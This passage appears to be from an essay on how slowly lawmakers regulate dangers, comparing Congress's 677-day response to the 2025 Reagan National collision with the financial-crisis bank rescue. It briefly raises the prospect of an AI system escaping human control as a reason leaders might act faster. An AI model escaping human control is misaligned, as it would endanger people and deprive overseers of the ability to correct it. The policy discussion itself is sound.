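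Lawmakers can be slow to regulate even when a danger affects them personally. Many members of Congress regularly fly through Reagan National Airport, yet after the 2025 collision near Washington, the House and Senate took 677 days just to agree on a bill. Some optimists expect leaders to act faster on AI than on earlier technologies because they would feel threatened by a system that escaped human control, which might endanger them in a way that a tanker spill in Alaska did not. The financial crisis gives this idea some support, since the House reversed its vote against the bank rescue within days of a sharp fall in share prices. But that law mainly provided money, and the new rules for banks came much later, so the collision is a more direct test.
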